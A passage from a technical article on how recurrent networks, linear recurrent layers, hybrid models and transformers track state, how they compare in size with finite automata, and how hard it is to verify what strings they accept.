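Most of the scores for other networks come from an earlier paper with slightly different tuning, so small differences in score mean little. Large failures are more informative. Networks with complex diagonal matrices can represent solutions to both tasks, but training rarely found them. RWKV-7 scored at chance on parity, but it had only two layers, and the construction for all automata uses four.

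Grazzi and colleagues trained DeltaNet on strings of 32 permutations of five objects, and the theory correctly predicted which inputs it can handle in one layer. When every input was a swap or left the order unchanged, one layer with β up to 2 learned the task fully, while five layers with β up to 1 failed just beyond the training length. With arbitrary permutations as inputs, no network got whole strings right even at length 30. Spreading each permutation over four input symbols helped, and a five-layer DeltaNet trained on strings of 64 symbols then remained accurate up to about 200 symbols, or 50 permutations.

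Siems and colleagues trained single layers of DeltaProduct on sequences of 128 permutations and tested them on sequences of up to 512. The layers needed two reflections per symbol to track permutations of three objects reliably and four for permutations of five, as expected from counting swaps. But two were also enough for all permutations of four objects and for the even permutations of five, where counting swaps suggests three and four. These two groups can be represented as the rotations of a cube and of a regular dodecahedron, and any rotation in three dimensions is a product of two reflections.

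The trained network apparently uses this form for four objects. In one of its heads (parallel copies of the recurrence), both values of β were close to 2 for all 24 permutations, and three dimensions accounted for over 95 percent of the variation in the vectors k. This is unusually direct evidence that training produced a construction the theory describes.

Adding layers was less effective than adding reflections. Siems and colleagues prove that a two-layer DeltaNet can track three objects with only one reflection per symbol, but trained two-layer networks did poorly on this task and three layers were needed. Five layers weren't enough to track five objects.

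The number of different input permutations also matters. Terzić and colleagues trained one-layer networks on strings of up to 40 permutations and tested them on up to 256. These are the best accuracies from three runs:

| Permutations of five objects | Different inputs | DeltaProduct, four reflections | PD-SSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 2 | 97.9 | 100 |
| Even | 12 | 60.5 | 100 |
| All | 4 | 88.7 | 100 |
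| All | 8 | 57.4 | 100 |
| All | 32 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

Both networks can represent every row of this table exactly, so the failures come from training. A two-layer complex diagonal network reached only 15.5 percent on the easiest task.

Terzić and colleagues also tested transitions described in English sentences of varying length, such as sentences about taking a bus or going for a run. They froze a language model with 1.5 billion parameters and replaced its last layer with a trainable recurrent layer. With PD-SSM, the model learned parity from texts of up to 25 sentences and still tracked it in longer ones. With complex diagonal matrices, it didn't learn parity.

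### Hybrid models

Linear recurrent networks have a hidden state of fixed size, so unlike transformers, they can't store an arbitrarily long list and later retrieve any item from it. Hybrid models combine recurrent and attention layers. Olmo Hybrid, a language model with 7 billion parameters, alternates three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a DeltaNet whose state can also decay, with one attention layer. Each recurrent layer stores about 550,000 numbers, or one megabyte, for a text of any length. A standard attention layer in a comparable model takes 512 megabytes for 32,000 tokens.

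Merrill and colleagues prove that a hybrid of recurrent and attention layers can solve a task that neither kind of layer can solve alone. The input is a list of bits, five variables that each point to a place in the list, and a series of swaps between the variables. The output is the bit to which the first variable finally points. The hybrid can track the swaps with its recurrent layers and then look up the bit with attention. A transformer of fixed depth can't track the swaps if TC0 and NC1 differ. A recurrent network can't store a long enough list, and this part of the proof needs no conjecture.

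They also prove that hybrids can solve every problem in NC1 if the input ends with enough blank tokens. By Barrington's theorem, a list of swaps can encode any such problem. The attention layers write this list into the blank positions, and the recurrent layers carry out the swaps. Transformers alone remain in TC0 even with blank tokens.

Small trained networks behaved as these theorems predict. On the combined task, the hybrid was essentially perfect with up to 128 swaps and 128 bits, while the accuracy of both the transformer and the recurrent network declined. The hybrid needed negative eigenvalues to do this. Without them, its accuracy at this size was 57 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On swaps alone, the recurrent network without negative eigenvalues fell to about 22 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing among five values. According to Merrill and colleagues,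 Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5 use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues. Grazzi and colleagues' theorem implies that these models' recurrent layers can't compute parity on strings of every length.

At full scale, Olmo Hybrid needed 49 percent fewer training tokens than Olmo 3, a similar transformer, to reach the same accuracy on a broad knowledge test. Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller models, with up to about a billion parameters, and fitted curves to the results. The curves predict that a transformer needs 1.3 times as many tokens as a hybrid at 1 billion parameters and 1.9 times as many at 70 billion, although the second figure is a long extrapolation.

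It's less clear that state tracking causes this gain. Merrill and colleagues argue that language modelling consists of many small tasks, and that a more expressive network can learn more of them from the same data. But replacing attention layers with recurrent ones changes much more than state tracking. Grazzi and colleagues compared DeltaNets with 1.3 billion parameters that differed only in the range of their eigenvalues. Allowing negative eigenvalues improved predictions on code and mathematics, where state tracking should matter most, but made them slightly worse on the general validation text.

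## Networks far smaller than their smallest automaton

The translation also works in reverse, from networks to automata. For some recurrent networks, the smallest automaton that accepts the same strings has a number of states exponential in the number of units. For some transformers, the number of states is doubly exponential in the size of the network.

### From a network to an automaton

A recurrent network of D threshold units is an automaton whose states are the network's possible hidden vectors. It has at most 2^D states, or 2^(pD) if each entry of the hidden vector has p bits.

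The automaton often needs fewer states than the network has possible vectors. The parity network with units a and c has four possible vectors. From (0, 0) it moves to (1, 0) after the first 1 and to (1, 1) after the second, and it never reaches (0, 1). Both (0, 0) and (1, 1) stand for "even", so merging them leaves the usual two states.

Other networks need all 2ᴰ states. Suppose D units store the last D input bits, shifting them along by one unit at each step, and the network outputs the oldest one. If two hidden vectors differ, reading more bits eventually moves the difference to the oldest position, where it changes the output. No two states can be merged, so with 20 units, the smallest equivalent automaton has 1,048,576 states.

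Independent parity counters come close to the same bound. To recognize the strings over a 20-letter alphabet in which every letter occurs an even number of times, an automaton must track 20 parities, which takes 2²⁰ states. A network can track them with 40 units by running 20 copies of the two-unit parity network in parallel, one for each letter.

### Nested brackets

In *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory* (2020), Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues studied strings of correctly nested brackets, with k types of bracket and at most m unclosed brackets at any time. For m = 2, the string ([]) is in the language, but ([)] closes its brackets in the wrong order and (([])) nests too deeply. They chose this language because clauses in natural language also nest, but rarely more than three deep.

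An automaton for this language has to remember the list of unclosed brackets. There are 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ such lists, or 111,111 for k = 10 and m = 5. Each needs its own state, because the closing brackets that complete one list are wrong for every other. (Hewitt and colleagues give the number of states as k^(m+1) − 1, which is exact for k = 2 but nine times too high here.)

A recurrent network can store the list as a stack. The hidden state has m slots, with the most recent unclosed bracket in the first. When the network reads an opening bracket, it moves every item down one slot and puts the new bracket in the first. When it reads a closing bracket, it removes the first item and moves the others up one slot.

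These two moves require different matrices, but a simple recurrent network has only one. Hewitt and colleagues therefore double the hidden state. At every step, the matrix computes the stack after an opening bracket in one half and the stack after a closing bracket in the other. The input symbol adds a large negative number to every entry of the half that doesn't apply, which sets that half to zero. At the next step, the network can read the stack by adding the two halves. For the string ([]) and three slots, this gives:

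| Symbol | Half for opening brackets | Half for closing brackets |
|---|---|---|
| ( | round, –, – | –, –, – |
| [ | square, round, – | –, –, – |
| ] | –, –, – | round, –, – |
| ) | –, –, – | –, –, – |

The network generates strings, so its output layer must give every permitted next symbol at least some fixed probability and every other symbol less than that. A closing bracket is permitted only if it matches the bracket in the first slot, an opening bracket only if the last slot is empty, and the end of the string only if all slots are empty. A linear output layer can check each of these conditions.

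With a one-hot code in each slot, the network has 2mk units. A binary code is shorter for large k, but the 1s in one code may include all the 1s in another. Hewitt and colleagues therefore also store the opposite of each bit and add some constant entries, which gives 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m units. The opposites aren't necessary, because an output unit with weight 1 wherever a code has a 1 and weight −1 wherever it has a 0 gets a higher sum from that code than from any other. With the all-zero code reserved for empty slots, 2m⌈log₂(k + 1)⌉ threshold units are enough.

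In Hewitt and colleagues' constructions, an LSTM needs half as many units as a simple recurrent network. Its gates can write to one stack slot and leave the others unchanged, so the items never move and one copy of the stack is enough.

The second column of numbers below is for a language with 100,000 bracket types, about the size of a large vocabulary:

| | k = 10, m = 5 | k = 100,000, m = 3 |
|---|---|---|
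| States of the automaton | 111,111 | about 10¹⁵ |
| Minsky's network | 2.2 million | about 2 × 10²⁰ |
| Simple network, one-hot slots | 100 | 600,000 |
| Simple network, binary codes with opposites | 110 | 300 |
| Simple network, binary codes only | 40 | 102 |
| LSTM, one-hot slots | 50 | 300,000 |
| LSTM, binary codes with opposites | 55 | 150 |
| Minimum number of bits | 17 | 50 |

The minimum in the last row follows from counting lists. There are kᵐ lists of m unclosed brackets, and the network needs a different hidden state for each because each requires a different sequence of closing brackets. A hidden state with D entries of p bits each can take at most 2^(pD) values, so pD must be at least m log₂ k. This holds however much computation the network does between symbols, because the argument doesn't depend on the update rule.

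Hewitt and colleagues also trained LSTMs of the size their formula gives, for 2 to 128 bracket types (k) and maximum depths (m) of 3 and 5. After training on 20 million symbols, the networks' error in predicting the right closing bracket was below 0.01 percent on strings up to twice as long as those in training. For large k and m, the training data contained only a small fraction of the possible stacks, so the networks can't have learned each stack as a separate state.

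### Looking back instead of remembering

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) shows that a two-layer transformer can generate the same bracket strings without carrying the stack from one symbol to the next. The first layer computes the depth at every position, and the second uses the depths to find the most recent unclosed opening bracket. Each position stores O(log k) numbers per layer, whatever the maximum depth. But the transformer stores these numbers for every position in the string, and their precision has to grow with the logarithm of the string's length.

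In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025, revised 2026), Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin prove a much larger gap in size between transformers and other models. They measure the size of a network, formula or automaton by the number of bits needed to write it down. For recurrent networks, the size also includes the precision, so storing long numbers can't make a network appear small.

One class of models is exponentially more succinct than another if there are a family of languages and positive constants c and d such that, whenever a language in the family needs a model of size s in the first class, it needs one of size at least 2^(c·sᵈ) in the second. The first class is doubly exponentially more succinct if that lower bound is 2^(2^(c·sᵈ)).

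Bergsträßer and colleagues compare transformers with three other classes:

| Compared with | Transformers are more succinct by |
|---|---|
| Formulas of linear temporal logic | An exponential |
| Recurrent networks with fixed precision | An exponential |
| Finite automata | A double exponential |

Linear temporal logic describes the order of events with operators such as "since" and "until". For example, a formula can state that every b comes right after an a. Any of these transformers can be translated into such a formula with at most an exponential increase in size, and into an automaton with at most a doubly exponential increase. The size gaps between transformers and formulas, and between transformers and automata, therefore can't be any larger.

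The transformers in these theorems use masked hard attention. Their heads may also look at later positions, and ties may go to the leftmost or the rightmost position. They have no position encodings, and the lower bounds hold with a constant number of bits per value. Such transformers can be far smaller than any equivalent automaton, but they can't compute parity, which an automaton can do with only two states.

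### Copying and counting rows

A simple copying task already gives all three gaps. Write a row of bits as a series of cells, each with an address, a bit and a separator. With two-bit addresses, the row 1, 0, 1, 1 becomes

001# 010# 101# 111#

where the spaces are only for readability. The language consists of strings that contain such a row twice in succession. To check the copy, every cell in the second row attends to the latest earlier cell with the same address and compares the two bits. The attention score is the number of address bits that match, so the right cell has the highest score. Another head checks that each address is one more than the address before it.

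With N-bit addresses, a row has 2ᴺ bits, but the transformer's size is polynomial in N. An automaton must store the whole first row before it reads the second, so it needs at least 2^(2ᴺ) states. For the same reason, a recurrent network needs at least 2ᴺ bits of hidden state. For N = 10, this means at least 1,024 bits for strings of 24,576 symbols.

Bergsträßer and colleagues use many rows instead of two. The rows record the successive tapes of a Turing machine that counts through all binary numbers with 2ⁿ digits. Each cell must be consistent with the cell before it and the cell with the same address in the previous row. A string is in the language only if it records the whole count correctly, so even the shortest string in the language has at least 2^(2ⁿ) rows, which is 65,536 for n = 4.

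The smallest automaton must have more states than the shortest accepted string has symbols. Otherwise, its run on that string would visit some state twice, and removing the symbols read between the two visits would give a shorter accepted string. The number of states is therefore doubly exponential in n. A recurrent network with fixed precision has at most 2^(pD) states, so pD must be at least 2ⁿ. A linear temporal logic formula must also be exponentially large, because any satisfiable formula is satisfied by a string of length at most exponential in the formula's size.

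These gaps are in description size, not in the memory used while the network runs. The transformer can be small because it keeps a vector for every symbol and can return to the first row at any time. The advantage is also smaller in practice than in the theorem. In the copying task with N = 10, the recurrent network needs 1,024 bits, far less than one recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid holds. Once n is even moderately large, every string in the counting language is too long to occur in practice, so an automaton that rejects everything would match the transformer on practical inputs.

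Bergsträßer and colleagues leave open how succinct transformers are when they use softmax attention and fixed precision. The machine-learning conference ICLR named their work one of its two outstanding papers of 2026. In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues praise its "strong conceptual message" despite critiques.

### The cost of verification

Small networks with very large automata are hard to analyze. Checking whether an automaton accepts any string requires searching for a path from the initial state to an accepting state, which takes time proportional to the number of transitions. The same search on a network may have to visit exponentially many states or more.

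Many safety questions come down to this one. Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, give the example of checking that a model rejects every input with a suspicious symbol. This is true exactly when the model accepts no input that contains such a symbol. The difficulty depends on the network:

| Model | Does it accept any string? |
|---|---|
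| Finite automaton | Linear time |
| Recurrent network of threshold units | PSPACE-complete |
| Linear recurrent network, diagonal matrices, constant precision | PSPACE-complete |
| Transformer with masked hard attention | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Linear recurrent network, diagonal matrices, logarithmic precision | Undecidable |

The result for threshold units comes from Šíma and Wiedermann's *Theory of Neuromata* (1998), and Alsmann and Lange prove the two results for linear recurrent networks. EXPSPACE is like PSPACE but allows exponential rather than polynomial memory. No EXPSPACE-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, and this doesn't depend on any conjecture.

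Bergsträßer and colleagues prove the transformer result with the same rows of cells. The rows can record the run of any Turing machine that uses exponentially many tape cells, and a small transformer can check whether the record is correct and ends in acceptance. The transformer accepts some string exactly when the machine accepts. An algorithm that decides whether a transformer accepts at least one string can therefore solve every problem in EXPSPACE. Deciding whether two of these transformers accept the same strings is just as hard.

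The exact complexity depends on how the transformer represents positions and numbers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) places the problem in NEXPTIME, a class contained in EXPSPACE, for transformers with periodic position encodings and a fixed number of bits. With logarithmic precision, the problem is undecidable for transformers too.

Limiting the input's length makes the problem easier. For linear recurrent networks, Alsmann and Lange prove that it is NP-complete if one considers only strings up to a given length and counts that length as part of the problem's size. This is still a worst-case result. Bergsträßer and colleagues suggest looking for classes of transformers that can't encode such large counters, and trying methods from automated hardware and software verification on other transformers.

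### Extracting an automaton from a trained network

One way to understand a trained network is to extract an automaton from it and analyze that instead. But the succinctness theorem shows that for some transformers, even the smallest exact automaton is doubly exponentially large, so no extraction method can write it down in a reasonable time.

A small automaton may still approximate the network well, but someone has to establish how closely the two agree. Suppose a candidate automaton has 100 states and the network has 40 threshold units. The network's automaton can have up to 2⁴⁰ states. If the two differ, the general bound guarantees only that they differ on some string of fewer than 2⁴⁰ + 100 symbols, or about a trillion, so agreement on short test strings doesn't prove that they are equivalent.

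*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that, with exact arithmetic, no algorithm can decide in general whether a probabilistic automaton and a recurrent language model with one layer of ReLUs assign the same weight to every string. With fixed precision the question is decidable, because the network has finitely many states, but searching through all of them may take too long.

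*Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) uses two methods to extract a compact automaton from a trained recurrent network. One groups nearby hidden vectors, and the other gradually pushes the network toward deterministic transitions during training. The paper then proves that the extracted automata are correct, but these proofs apply to the networks themselves only under additional conditions.

### Why most automata don't compress

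The bracket network is consistent with the counting bounds, which apply to most automata but not all. For a two-symbol alphabet and weights of polynomial size, most automata with 111,111 states need at least on the order of √111,111, or about 333, threshold units. The bracket automaton is a rare exception because its language needs at most 40 units.

By the earlier count, networks with 40 hidden units can match fewer than one in 2^1,790,000 of the automata in the circular family with 111,111 states. Almost every member has an essentially random transition table, which 40 units can't store. The bracket automaton's table instead follows from one short rule about a stack.

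Hewitt and colleagues present their result as a partial explanation of why recurrent networks do well on the nested structure of language. *On Efficiently Representing Regular Languages as RNNs* (Svete, Chan and Cotterell, 2024) shows that nesting isn't the reason for the compression. An n-gram model over an alphabet Σ has no nested structure, yet a network can represent its |Σ|^(n−1) states with O(n log |Σ|) units by storing the last n − 1 symbols.

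Both examples generalize to machines with a stack of limited height. A network can be far smaller than such a machine's smallest automaton if each step moves the stored symbols by a simple fixed rule, such as shifting every item by one slot. This isn't true in general if the next stack can be an arbitrary function of the old stack and the input, because any finite automaton can be written in this form. In parity counters and the five-object automaton, each state also combines a few parts, and each input symbol changes those parts in a simple way.

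For the network to stay small, the outputs need structure too. In the bracket language, the permitted next symbols depend only on whether the stack is empty or full and on its first item. If the odds between two opening brackets were instead a different prime number for each of the 11,111 stacks that still have room, the prime-number argument for language models would apply. A network of threshold units with a linear output layer would need about 11,000 units to reproduce the probabilities exactly, even though 40 units would still be enough to compute its transitions.
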